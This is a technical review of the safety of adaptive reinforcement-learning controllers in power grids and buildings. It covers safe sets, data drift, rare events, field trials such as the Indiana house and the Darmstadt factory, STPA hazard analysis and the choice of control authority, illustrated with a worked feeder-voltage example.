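# Safety of Adaptive Learning Controllers in Energy Systems: Assurance, Rare Events and Data Drift

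## What adaptive learning controllers do in an energy system

A learning controller is a control program that chooses actions using a rule that a computer has fitted to data from measurements or simulations. The rule may contain thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually. An ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, such as moving the transformer down one step if the voltage is too high. Engineers have proposed learning controllers for power grids, power plants, buildings and data centres. Some are adaptive, which means that their parameters keep changing after installation, either continuously or through frequent retraining. This can help them adjust to changes in equipment, customers and weather, but it also makes their safety harder to show, because the controller in use may differ from the tested version.

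### What has to stay within limits

Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, so the whole grid shares one frequency, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; a surplus speeds them up. The inertia of the spinning generators slows these changes. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics and add little inertia, so frequency swings become larger and faster. This problem motivates *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022).

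Voltage can be too high at one end of a street and too low at the other. Engineers usually give it in per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% above nominal. Voltage depends on both the active power flowing along the line, which delivers energy, and the reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle and delivers no net energy. Equipment can raise the voltage around it by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power.

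Line loading is the current through a line or transformer compared with its rating, which is set mostly by heat. Heat makes conductors sag and insulation age, but metal and oil take time to warm up, so a line can often carry an overload for some minutes even if the same overload would ruin it over a day. Temperature is also limited directly in boiler tubes, server rooms and flats.

The safe set is the collection of acceptable states. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe it in terms of bounds on voltage, line flow and temperature, together with stability conditions on voltage, frequency and generator rotor angles. They point out that limiting a controller's actions is easy, since a designer can forbid settings above the equipment's rating. Keeping the resulting state inside the safe set is much harder, because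 the designer has to predict how a nonlinear grid will respond.

A small invented example helps. A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to its customers. Let *d* be the feeder's net demand in megawatts (consumption minus local generation) and *q* the reactive power, in megavars, that inverters on the feeder supply. Inverters are the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Suppose that the voltage at the far end is

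v = 1 − 0.02*d* + 0.02*q*

and that the safe set is 0.95 ≤ v ≤ 1.05. With a demand of 2 MW and no reactive power, v is 0.96. At 3 MW it drops to 0.94, outside the safe set, and 3 megavars from the inverters bring it back to 1.00. Real feeders have many measuring points and do not behave linearly, but the sum is enough to show most of what can go wrong.

### Who acts, and how fast

Protection relays act first. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement crosses a threshold, typically within a fraction of a second. Opening the breaker protects the equipment but interrupts service.

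Automatic control works over fractions of a second to minutes and is meant to keep the relays from having to act. Frequency control has a fast stage that stops the deviation and a slow stage that returns the frequency to nominal. Voltage control can also be split into fast and slow stages. *Robust, Deep, and Reinforcement Learning for Management of Communication and Power Networks* (2022) describes a scheme that sets capacitors, which are switched devices, once per interval and adjusts inverters in every shorter slot within it. Human operators work over minutes to days. They switch lines, reschedule power plants and decide what to do when automatic control reaches its limits.

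These layers can fail together, as they did in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, attributes that blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. It does not list a learning controller among them. Earlier that day, operators had used agreed measures to damp the oscillations. These measures reduced the load on the lines, which raises voltage. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low during the oscillations.

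The timeline in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) starts with the loss of 355 MW of generation in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 1,655 MW had been lost by 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had opened. Generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Many renewable plants ran in a fixed mode in which their reactive power followed their own output and did not respond to voltage. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to restore the frequency, operated but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. About 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unconnected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect it by manual switching.

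The voltage limits also played a part. On the 400 kV network, the upper limit was 420 kV (1.05 per unit) in Portugal, but Spain sometimes allowed 435 kV (nearly 1.09 per unit), which left little room below the voltage at which generators disconnect. A safe set needs a margin between its limit and the point at which the next layer acts, so reviewers of a learning controller should ask for that margin as well as the limit.

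A learning controller belongs in the middle layer, but much of the machine learning in the industry does not control anything. ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists its current uses as forecasting and detecting odd market prices in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, urges caution with systems that directly influence control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice. (Operational technology means the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment.) The guidance advises owners to limit active control that has no human in the loop. No person can approve each action during a 24-second collapse, though, so for fast controllers it makes more sense to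 require human approval before a changed controller goes into service.

### How a learning controller is made

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The policy is the function that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. At each step the policy receives the state *s* and puts out an action *a*; the grid, or a simulation of it, moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward *R*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters *θ* to raise the expected total

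J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On the feeder, the reward might be the distance of v from 1.00 with a minus sign in front. After enough trials, the policy supplies reactive power when demand is high and absorbs it when local generation is high, although no engineer wrote that down.

A typical research example is *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2020). Its central controller collects the generators' frequencies and, after a disturbance, adjusts the power output of electronic converters to keep the frequency within set thresholds. The controller was tested in detailed simulations of a standard 14-node grid. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* takes a more conservative approach, adding a learned policy to an established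 frequency controller. The learned policy shapes the response in the first seconds after a disturbance, and the established controller guarantees that the frequency returns to its nominal value.

Controllers that learn by trial and error make mistakes during training, which is why much of this work is done in simulation. Su and colleagues report that training on real equipment is rare and mainly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management. However, the simulator's accuracy limits how well the resulting policy can perform on a real grid.

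The score is another weak point. The simplest ways to include a limit are to subtract a penalty for breaking it or to cap the average violation over time. Su and colleagues class such limits as soft, because training encourages the policy to respect them but does not guarantee that it will. One measure in their review adds up how far each voltage strays beyond 0.05 per unit from nominal. Suppose a feeder sits at 1.10 per unit for one hour in a hundred and stays within the limit otherwise. The average excess is 0.0005, which would pass a cap of 0.001 even though customers' equipment spent an hour at 10% overvoltage.

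The other common design uses a conventional optimiser with a model learned from data. In predictive control, a computer uses a model of the plant to search for the sequence of actions that gives the best predicted result within the limits, applies the first action, measures again and repeats. The limits are explicit and a reviewer can read them, but they apply to predicted states. If the learned model estimates that each megavar of reactive power raises the feeder voltage by 0.01 when the true figure is 0.02, then at a demand of 3 MW the optimiser selects 6 megavars and predicts a voltage of 1.00, but the actual voltage is 1.06.

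With either construction, what matters most for assurance is what happens to the parameters after installation:

- A fixed controller keeps the parameters it had at the end of training. Engineers can test that one frozen version (a snapshot with fixed parameters) for as long as they like. It is a learning controller but not an adaptive one.
- A controller retrained at intervals gets new parameters every night, month or season. Between updates it is a frozen version, so engineers have something to test each time, provided that the interval leaves room for the test.
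- A continuously changing controller adjusts its parameters as it runs. No version lasts long enough to test, and the evidence has to concern the update rule itself: where it can take the parameters, starting from where, on what data.

Vendors may call all of these "AI-based control". A buyer should ask which one is on offer before asking anything else.

### Drift and rare events

Data drift is a lasting change in the data that a model works on. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same. For example, after a run of hotter summers, buildings respond to 38 °C as they always did, but a demand model whose training data reached 38 °C only twice now receives that input every July. In concept drift, the relation itself changes. Once households install rooftop solar, a hot clear noon that used to bring air conditioning and a net demand of 2 MW on the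 feeder brings a net export of 2 MW instead. A policy that sets reactive power from the weather forecast still supplies its usual 2 megavars when it should absorb 2 megavars. The export and the supplied reactive power each raise the voltage by 0.04, which takes it from 1 to 1.08 per unit.

Whether a change causes concept drift or covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. Rooftop solar causes concept drift for a model that predicts demand from weather. For a model that predicts voltage from demand and reactive power, it causes only covariate shift, because the feeder equation still holds and *d* has moved into negative values. If the utility replaced the cable, the 0.02 in that equation would change, and the second model would have concept drift. CISA uses "AI model drift" for both new data unlike the training data and changes to the process. One term is adequate for a warning, but the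 two problems need different remedies. Covariate shift calls for more data from the new range of inputs, whereas concept drift makes some of the old data wrong.

A rare event is a condition so infrequent that the training data contain few or no examples of it, such as an ice storm or a cascade like the Iberian one. Normal conditions soon return, so for a controller that learns as it runs, a rare event is nearly the opposite of drift, which persists.

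The feeder shows why. Suppose that the controller keeps an estimate of noon demand and sets *q* equal to it, which holds v at 1.00 when the estimate is right. Each day it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the demand it has just measured. An error of more than 2.5 MW takes the voltage out of the safe set. The estimate starts at 2 MW, and two things can happen:

| | Fast learning, α = 0.75 | Slow learning, α = 0.05 |
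|---|---|---|
| Rare event: after a storm the feeder carries a neighbour's customers for one day, demand is 6 MW, then 2 MW again | Voltage the next noon is 1.06, outside the safe set | Voltage the next noon is 1.004 |
| Drift: rooftop solar changes demand to −2 MW for good (all at once, for simplicity) | One noon outside the safe set | Ten noons outside the safe set |

The storm causes a breach of the limit that day whatever the value of α. The fast learner then causes a second breach on an ordinary day because it has adjusted to the storm as if the change were permanent. The slow learner has the opposite problem with the solar panels, adjusting too slowly to a change that lasts. No single value of α suits both cases, and they look alike on the first day because the estimate is wrong by 4 MW in each. Only data from later days can show whether the change is lasting, and some storms do leave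 a permanent change behind.

One practical approach is to use separate models. ERCOT averages seven models to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather. It also warns that power system models need continuous tuning because the grid changes, sometimes very fast.

### Why one test is not enough

Ordinary assurance tests a fixed design once. Engineers write down what the equipment must do and under which conditions (its operating domain), test it against that description, record the exact configuration and approve it. If someone changes the design, they test again. This works as long as the device in service has not changed since it passed and its surroundings stay within the tested conditions.

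Learning controllers are difficult to assure even when neither the controller nor its surroundings change. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021), a frequency-control policy trained with penalties stayed within its limits during training but broke them in testing. Good performance in training is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a fixed controller needs separate tests like any other equipment. After those tests, operating conditions can still drift beyond the ones tested, even if the controller stays the same.

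An adaptive controller keeps changing after it has been tested. Nightly retraining produces 365 versions a year, and an update every five minutes produces more than 105,000, so a two-week test campaign cannot be repeated for every version. The owner cannot dismiss individual updates as too small to matter, because many small changes in one direction add up to a different controller. CISA therefore asks owners to validate performance continuously and to set thresholds at which control reverts to a system without AI.

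Monitoring the voltage in service may not reveal an error in the controller's model, because the controller's own actions shape the data it learns from. While the feeder controller works well, *q* equals *d* and the voltage stays at 1.00. A model with 0.01 in place of both coefficients fits that record exactly as well as the true model, so refitting can move the controller from the true model to the wrong one without changing the voltage readings. If the substation voltage then drops by 0.06 after months of perfect readings, a controller using the wrong model adds 6 megavars when 3 would be enough, and the feeder voltage rises to 1.06.

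## What field deployments have shown

Engineers have tried learning controllers on real equipment far less often than in simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 studies of data-centre control by where the test took place. Eighteen used simulation alone, and five used physical hardware or a working facility. One person did the sorting, from abstracts, so the counts are rough. For building climate control, the paper cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of the reinforcement learning studies used a real building.

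The learning controllers that reached real equipment often supervised ordinary controllers rather than driving the equipment directly. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for reinforcement learning in a heating or cooling system: tuning an existing feedback loop, replacing the loop, working together with predictive control, and choosing the setpoints (target values) that ordinary loops then follow. In both the house and the factory described below, the learning controller chose setpoints or switched units on and off, while ordinary controllers ran the compressors, pumps and valves. This limits the damage a bad policy can do, but it also means that a successful trial is weak evidence for a controller that drives the equipment directly.

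### Cooling and heating buildings

The best-known deployment is in Google's data centres. Su and colleagues describe a controller from the AI company DeepMind that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible cooling actions, and picks the one that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. They also list a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe, where learning controllers began controlling the heating and cooling in 2020 after training in a detailed simulation of it.

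DeepMind and Google later took their method to two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the policies learned from past operating data before going live, and the savings were measured against Trane's own hand-written control rules. Rawat also cautions that this was a live experiment, not a lasting rollout. The savings are not evidence of safety, because a cooling plant can also save energy by letting the building run slightly too warm.

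The same problem occurred, with the temperatures reversed, in a house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares a reinforcement learning controller with a predictive controller, each run for one month in the same occupied house, which has a heat pump. The baseline was days when the thermostat followed the occupants' own settings. Both controllers planned 24 hours ahead with a simple thermal model and sent the thermostat a new setting every hour. The predictive controller kept its model fixed, while the reinforcement learning controller adjusted both its model and the weights it gave to comfort and energy every midnight.

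After correcting for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues estimated that the learning controller saved 20.9% of energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and the predictive controller 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). The intervals are wide, each estimate comes from only 23 usable days, and the two controllers ran in different winters. The learning controller also kept the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C, compared with 19.1 °C under the predictive controller and 19.9 °C under the occupants' settings. When they compared energy use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for the learning controller and 11.3% for the predictive one. Most of the learning controller's saving therefore seems to have come from keeping the house colder.

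The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month the learning controller ran. The first report came on the second day, when the house had become cold, and the controller quickly shifted its weights towards comfort. The other two came weeks later, when the house was at 18 °C, a temperature the occupants' schedule allowed. The controller had stayed within its limit, so the fault lay in the limit. Whoever approves a safe set for a building should check it with the occupants as well as against the thermostat's schedule.

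The parameter drift is more worrying than the cold. The parameter for the area through which sunlight heats the house started near zero and became negative, so in the controller's model sunshine cooled the house. Most of the other parameters were still changing when the month ended. Mulayim and colleagues offer two reasons. The controller never varied the heating just to gather informative data, and the heat pump often drew a different amount of power than planned, because the thermostat accepted only half-degree steps and relied on its own sensor in another part of the house. The controller still saved energy, so an owner who checked only the energy bill would have missed the fault.

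The learning controller had three safeguards. A fixed rule blocked any setting below 17 °C, the manufacturer's own controls ran the heat pump, and the policy began by imitating the previous thermostat operation. Communication or measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for a total of about seven days. Such failures do more harm to an adaptive controller than to a fixed one. If a command is lost on the way to the thermostat, a fixed controller loses one action, but an adaptive one may also record the command as carried out and learn from a response that its action did not cause. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for learning.

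This one month is a large share of the evidence for homes. Mulayim and colleagues count only 43 days of earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, across four studies.

### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The clearest numbers on the gap between simulation and reality come from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its heating network has a boiler, two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a controller that trained in a simulator and then ran the real network for three days. The controller made a decision every three minutes and did not learn during the trial.

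The plant's ordinary rule-based controller served as the fallback controller, the simpler and trusted one that takes over when something goes wrong. It stepped in whenever the temperature in the buffer tank left the range of 45 to 85 °C (40 to 85 °C outside production) and handed control back once the temperature had returned. The same rule-based controller was also the standard of comparison:

| | Simulation, 90 days: rule-based | Simulation, 90 days: learning | Real plant, 3 days: rule-based | Real plant, 3 days: learning |
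|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of a heat and power unit (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learning controller cut operating costs by 18% compared with the rule-based controller and held the temperature slightly better. On the real plant, it cost 4% more to run than the rule-based controller, and the water fell short of its target temperature by three times as much. Three days are too few to measure the gap between the controllers precisely, and the heat stores did not start each real run at the same temperature. The cost difference could easily be chance. The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because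 the rule-based controller's shortfall was 1.1 °C in both settings.

Engineers had calibrated the simulator against the plant, and over a two-day check its energy totals came within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. The problem was probably that the learned policy ran the plant in an unusual way. It kept the heat store active all the time, switched it often between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. A simulator that is accurate for a plant's normal operation can be inaccurate for a pattern that nobody has tried. Training makes this worse because it favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. A reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison between simulator and plant while the learned policy is running the plant, even if only for a few supervised hours.

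Lademann and colleagues describe the controller as operationally stable on the real plant. The evaluation continued through any intervention by the fallback, so readers of such a trial also need to know how often the fallback acted and for how long. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published scenario data and results in *Supplementary Material* that provide a starting point for checking. The material also covers a predictive controller and a market-based controller on the same network.

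A controller that skips the simulator and learns on the equipment from the start can perform poorly at first. In a wind farm, each turbine slows the air for the ones behind it, so turning the front turbines slightly away from the wind can raise the total output. In simulations of a four-turbine farm, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, found that an untrained controller produced about 12% less power than pointing every turbine into the wind. Training it first on a standard model of the airflow removed nearly all of that loss. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) presents a method that learns without a simulator or trial and error on the plant. Its tests took place in a wind tunnel, which is closer to a real wind farm than a simulation but is not a field trial.

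### Voltage control on working networks

Chubu Electric Power Grid has used a learned voltage controller in Japan's Nagano region since 16 May 2023. The network there carries power over long distances from large plants, and solar generation has made its voltage fluctuate more. Under the old method, generators held voltages that engineers had calculated for the most severe conditions. Transformer taps and reactive-power equipment did most of the adjusting, and operating them more often risked raising their maintenance costs.

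In *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*, Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) describe how their company calculated the best settings for one year of historical grid data and trained models to reproduce them. In operation, the models turn live measurements into settings for the generators, taps and reactive-power equipment. The learning takes place offline, and the controller does not experiment on the grid. Fukuzawa and colleagues conclude that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with this assistance. Because their company runs the system, an outside reviewer would want to see the number of voltage breaches and tap operations before and after it adopted the models. The training data also covers only one winter and one typhoon season.

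The other network trial is much shorter. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* (2026) describes software that coordinates the inverters already connected to a local network. The team first connected commercial inverters to a real-time grid simulation in the laboratory, where they could see how the controller performed when messages arrived late. They then moved to two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind-energy test facility and a university microgrid (a small local network) that includes a data centre.

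Sandia National Laboratories ran its field test for one full day with the controller and one without. Voltage at the site is usually about 5% above nominal, which would be the upper limit of 1.05 on the example feeder, and the controller brought it closer to the intended value. Two days of data are too few to separate the controller's effect from differences in sunshine and demand. Switching the controller on and off on alternate days for a few weeks would separate them much better at little extra cost. Sandia does not state whether the controller kept learning in the field or what takes over if it fails, and a utility would need to know both before installing it.

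### Tests on a model of New England's grid

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, the region's grid operator. Despite the title, they ran every test in simulation, using the operator's own detailed network model. They merged the model's roughly 21,000 nodes into a network of about 1,200 nodes and 3,400 branches.

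They first tested whether a controller still works after training on an inaccurate model, using two smaller standard grids, with 14 and 200 nodes, instead of the New England model. During training, they gave the controller wrong values for line impedance, which determines how much the voltage changes along a line. In the hardest case, every line's value had a random error of up to 20%. When tested on the correct grid, the controller still corrected the voltages, usually in a single step, and the errors mainly affected energy losses.

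The feeder example shows why errors of this size may do little harm. Suppose the controller overestimates the effect of demand by 20%, using 0.024 instead of 0.02, and underestimates the effect of reactive power by 20%, using 0.016. At a demand of 3 MW, it supplies 4.5 megavars instead of the correct 3, and the voltage settles at 1.03, still inside the safe set. In the previous section, the voltage reached 1.06 when the controller underestimated the effect of reactive power by half. The Darmstadt simulator's energy totals were also within a few per cent, yet the controller trained on it performed worse than the old rules. A test that changes only the line values cannot show the effect of leaving a delay, a faulty sensor or another controller's behaviour out of the simulator.

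Shi and colleagues also tested whether the controller could handle equipment outages it had not met in training, this time using the New England model. They trained it on 20 selected outages of one or two elements, then tested it on 10 new ones in 5,000 scenarios with varying conditions. The controller removed every voltage violation in one step.

This result is encouraging but narrow. A network with 3,400 branches has almost 5.8 million possible pairs of branch outages, and the researchers chose the ten test cases themselves. The simulation also computes only the steady state after each change, not the oscillations and delays before it. In the Iberian blackout, generators disconnected one after another within seconds, and a steady-state calculation would have missed that sequence.

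### How much time on real equipment would be enough

Of the trials described here, only the one in Indiana clearly tested a controller that kept learning, and it covered one house. (The section on releasing updates discusses another self-updating building controller.) The only case on a transmission network is Nagano, where the models learn offline and operators remain involved. None of these trials was designed to test a rare event.

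Waiting for a rare event to happen during a trial is also impractical. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on average once in ten years and is equally likely on any day. A three-day trial has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including it, and a one-month trial about 1 in 120. Even three years of service, roughly what Nagano has had, give only about a 1 in 4 chance. An adaptive controller also keeps changing, so the version running when the event occurs will not be the one that ran for most of the trial.

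Field trials are much better at exposing everyday faults than rare ones. In Indiana, lost commands and a mismatch between two temperature sensors showed up within a month. At the Darmstadt plant, three days of operation cast doubt on 90 days of good results in simulation. Owners should expect a trial to find such problems and should plan separate tests for storms, equipment outages and attacks.

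## Deciding what the controller may change and where its limits lie

More training would not have corrected the temperature limit that left the Indiana house cold. Before anyone trains a learning controller, its owner has to identify the hazards it could cause and decide which states count as safe, under which conditions it may act, and how much authority it has over the equipment.

### The feeder written as inequalities

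The feeder example needs a little more detail for this. It now has one measuring point, or bus, at the far end of the line. Every five minutes the controller reads the voltage v there and changes the inverters' reactive power q by an amount u. The next reading is

v(t+1) = v(t) + X u(t) + w(t),

where w is the change from all other causes, mainly demand and solar output. From here on, q and u are in units of 20 megavars, so 1 megavar is 0.05. X is normally 0.4, which describes the same feeder as before, since 1 megavar still moves the voltage by 0.02. After switching, when operators supply the line by a longer route, X can reach 0.8.

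*Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies this equation to a whole network, with X as a matrix and the voltages squared. The paper points out that parts of a distribution grid may change configuration as often as every hour, and that the operator may lack an up-to-date record of its layout. The owner therefore has to plan for a doubled X as an ordinary condition.

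The limits are

0.95 ≤ v(t) ≤ 1.05 and −0.3 ≤ q(t) ≤ 0.3.

The limits on the voltage v define the safe set. The limits on the reactive power q are set by the inverters' rating, 6 megavars in either direction. If demand and sunshine can move the voltage by 0.01 between two actions, the controller has to aim for the narrower band from 0.96 to 1.04 to keep v within its limits.

The owner should then check that the task is possible. Yeh and colleagues assume that for every disturbance and every X in the stated range, some setting within the equipment's rating brings the voltage inside the band with a margin. On the feeder with X at 0.4, the inverters can raise the voltage by at most 0.12. A demand of 8 MW lowers the voltage to 0.84, and full inverter output raises it to 0.96. At 9 MW, no controller can raise it above 0.94, which is below the band, so the owner needs more equipment or a lower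 limit on demand.

Limits should come from equipment ratings, relay settings and what customers' appliances tolerate. The training team can then build a reward to suit them. A common mistake is to copy the safe set from the reward, whose designer chose its numbers to make learning work. Other gains in the reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking a limit. For example, a reward might subtract 1 point for each 0.01 outside the voltage band and add 2 points whenever the inverters can stay idle. A voltage of 0.94 with idle inverters then scores 1, while holding 0.95 with the inverters running scores 0, so training favours the breach. S&P Global reported that the US Department of Energy raised a related concern in 2024, that an AI model may put economic gain ahead of grid reliability, with the greatest risk in extreme weather.

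### Hazards with no part broken

A learning controller can cause harm while every sensor and inverter works, so traditional hazard analysis, which looks for components that can fail and traces what follows, misses much of what can go wrong. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a model of accidents that covers more than component failures. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2020) traces accidents to inadequate control.

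Thomas (2018) gives the example of the Boeing 787's battery. One computer detects smoke in the battery bay, then turns on fans and opens valves to vent it. A separate power management system shuts down electronics when the battery discharges rapidly. If it shuts down the fans, the smoke stays in the aircraft even though both systems have done what their designers specified. Thomas adds that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents.

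Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out the steps of the method for AI systems:

1. Name the losses that matter to the people affected, the hazards (states that could lead to those losses) and the boundary of what the owner can control.
2. Draw the control loops. Each has a controller, the process that it controls, the actions going down and the feedback coming back. The controller also has a process model, its internal picture of the process.
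3. List the unsafe control actions. Each entry names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong (given, missing or badly timed), the context and the hazard that results.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance through missing feedback or an outdated process model, and write a requirement that prevents it.

A diagram of an adaptive controller needs at least two loops. In one, the policy controls the inverters. In the other, the learning algorithm controls the policy by changing its parameters. The table covers both loops for the feeder. Each case starts either from a reading of 0.94 with q at zero or from a steady 1.00 with q at 0.15 and a demand of 3 MW. X is 0.4 unless the table gives another value.

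| Unsafe control action | Context | Voltage | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy raises q by 0.15 to correct 0.94 | Switching has raised X to 0.8 | 1.06 | Choose actions that are safe for every X from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Policy raises q by 0.15 a second time | The first increase worked, but the reading is an old one | 1.06 | Ignore readings more than a minute old |
| Policy leaves q at 0.15 between actions | Demand falls from 3 MW to zero within five minutes | 1.06 | Give the inverters a fast local response to high voltage |
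| Policy leaves q at 0.15 for hours | The link to the inverters fails and demand falls to zero overnight | 1.06 | Switch the inverters to a fallback setting after two missed messages |
| Learning algorithm cuts the model's X to 0.2, so the policy raises q by 0.3 to correct 0.94 | The true X is still 0.4 | 1.06 | Reject any update that puts X outside 0.4 to 0.8 |

Only the failed link involves a broken part. The numbers are chosen so that every case ends at 1.06, because in practice an engineer could not distinguish the cases from an overvoltage alarm alone. To find the cause, the engineer needs a log of switch positions, message times and parameter versions.

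STPA has been little tested for this use. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three AI systems, one of which used reinforcement learning, and found that it needed only a few adaptations, but their cases came from medicine and creative work. *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) applied it to a grid battery as an alternative to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often failures will occur, and concluded that STPA may be more cost-effective. Neither study covers a grid controller that keeps learning. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its list is only as complete as the analysts' knowledge of the feeder. For example, analysts who didn't know about the longer supply route would leave out the first row of the table.

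### Ranking the consequences

A utility with several possible uses for AI also has to decide which ones deserve the most scrutiny. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report, proposes a consequence-based assessment for this. The assessment divides an AI system's performance into availability (whether it is running), accuracy, and speed or delay. The analyst then works out how a failure of each would affect the grid, using criteria such as the size and length of an outage, injuries, damaged equipment, cost, and how hard the system becomes to reason about.

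Stewart and colleagues rate the risk to eleven grid applications from ten kinds of attack on machine learning. They rate predictive maintenance lowest, since a wrong forecast mostly means servicing a machine too early or too late. They rate autonomous grid control, which changes protection and reroutes power in real time, highest. Some of the problems they list can occur without an attacker. For instance, when operators give feedback to damp brief disturbances, an autonomous controller can gradually learn less robust settings. Stewart and colleagues base the ratings on their own judgement and warn that the same application could rank differently at another utility.

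They also rate the consequences of doing without AI as moderate for autonomous grid control and high for fault detection. By those ratings, utilities need AI less urgently for grid control, where its failures are most dangerous, than for fault detection, which is a reason to grant direct control slowly.

*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns the approach into worksheets. The user scores nine kinds of consequence from 0 to 5 and adds them up. A total of 0 to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high, and medium and high totals require a deeper analysis. Adding up the scores can hide a severe hazard. A controller that could kill someone and black out a region for days would score 5 each for safety, lost load and outage duration. If it scored zero on everything else, its total of 15 would count as low risk. Cost and reputation would raise the total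 in practice, but an owner should not rely on that. A simple fix is to require the deeper analysis whenever safety scores 4 or 5.

The workbook's catalogue of uses offers a second check, because its levels depend largely on how much time people have to review an output before it takes effect. The closest match to the feeder controller is software that coordinates solar panels, batteries and other small resources, which is in the second-highest level. The highest level is for systems that act within milliseconds to seconds.

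### How much authority to give

A learning controller can advise an operator, send setpoints to a trusted controller, or command the equipment directly. Suppose the feeder voltage is 1.00, q is zero, and the controller produces the output that would raise the voltage most within its authority. In the setpoint option, an ordinary regulator in the inverters accepts only voltage targets between 0.98 and 1.02.

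| Authority | Worst voltage after one wrong output (after switching) | Time left to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 1.00 if the operator rejects it, 1.12 (1.24) if the operator accepts it | Up to five minutes before the next recommendation |
| Setpoint for a trusted regulator | 1.02 (1.02) | No deadline, since the voltage stays in the safe set |
| Direct command, no cap on u | 1.12 (1.24) | None |
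| Direct command, at most 1 megavar per action | 1.02 (1.04) | Ten minutes (five minutes) until repeated errors break the limit |

Protection would disconnect equipment well before the voltage reached 1.24, so that figure mainly shows how far outside the safe set a single command could push it. The cap on each action slows recovery only slightly here. After a sudden drop to 0.94, the first capped step already brings the voltage back to 0.96.

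Letting the controller adjust setpoints looks best for this feeder, and most controllers that have reached real equipment work this way. This offers protection only if the regulator remains stable when X doubles, which the next section covers, and the permitted range of setpoints is right, as the cold house example showed.

Advice is safe only if someone checks it. One feeder produces 288 recommendations a day. An operator responsible for fifty such feeders would receive ten a minute, and would soon be approving them unread. There is also a cost if nobody answers, because a voltage of 0.94 stays at 0.94. Stewart and colleagues warn that people lose skills when automation takes over their tasks, so the operator's ability to overrule the controller may weaken over the years in which the owner is relying on it. (The section on the safety case covers official guidance on human oversight.)

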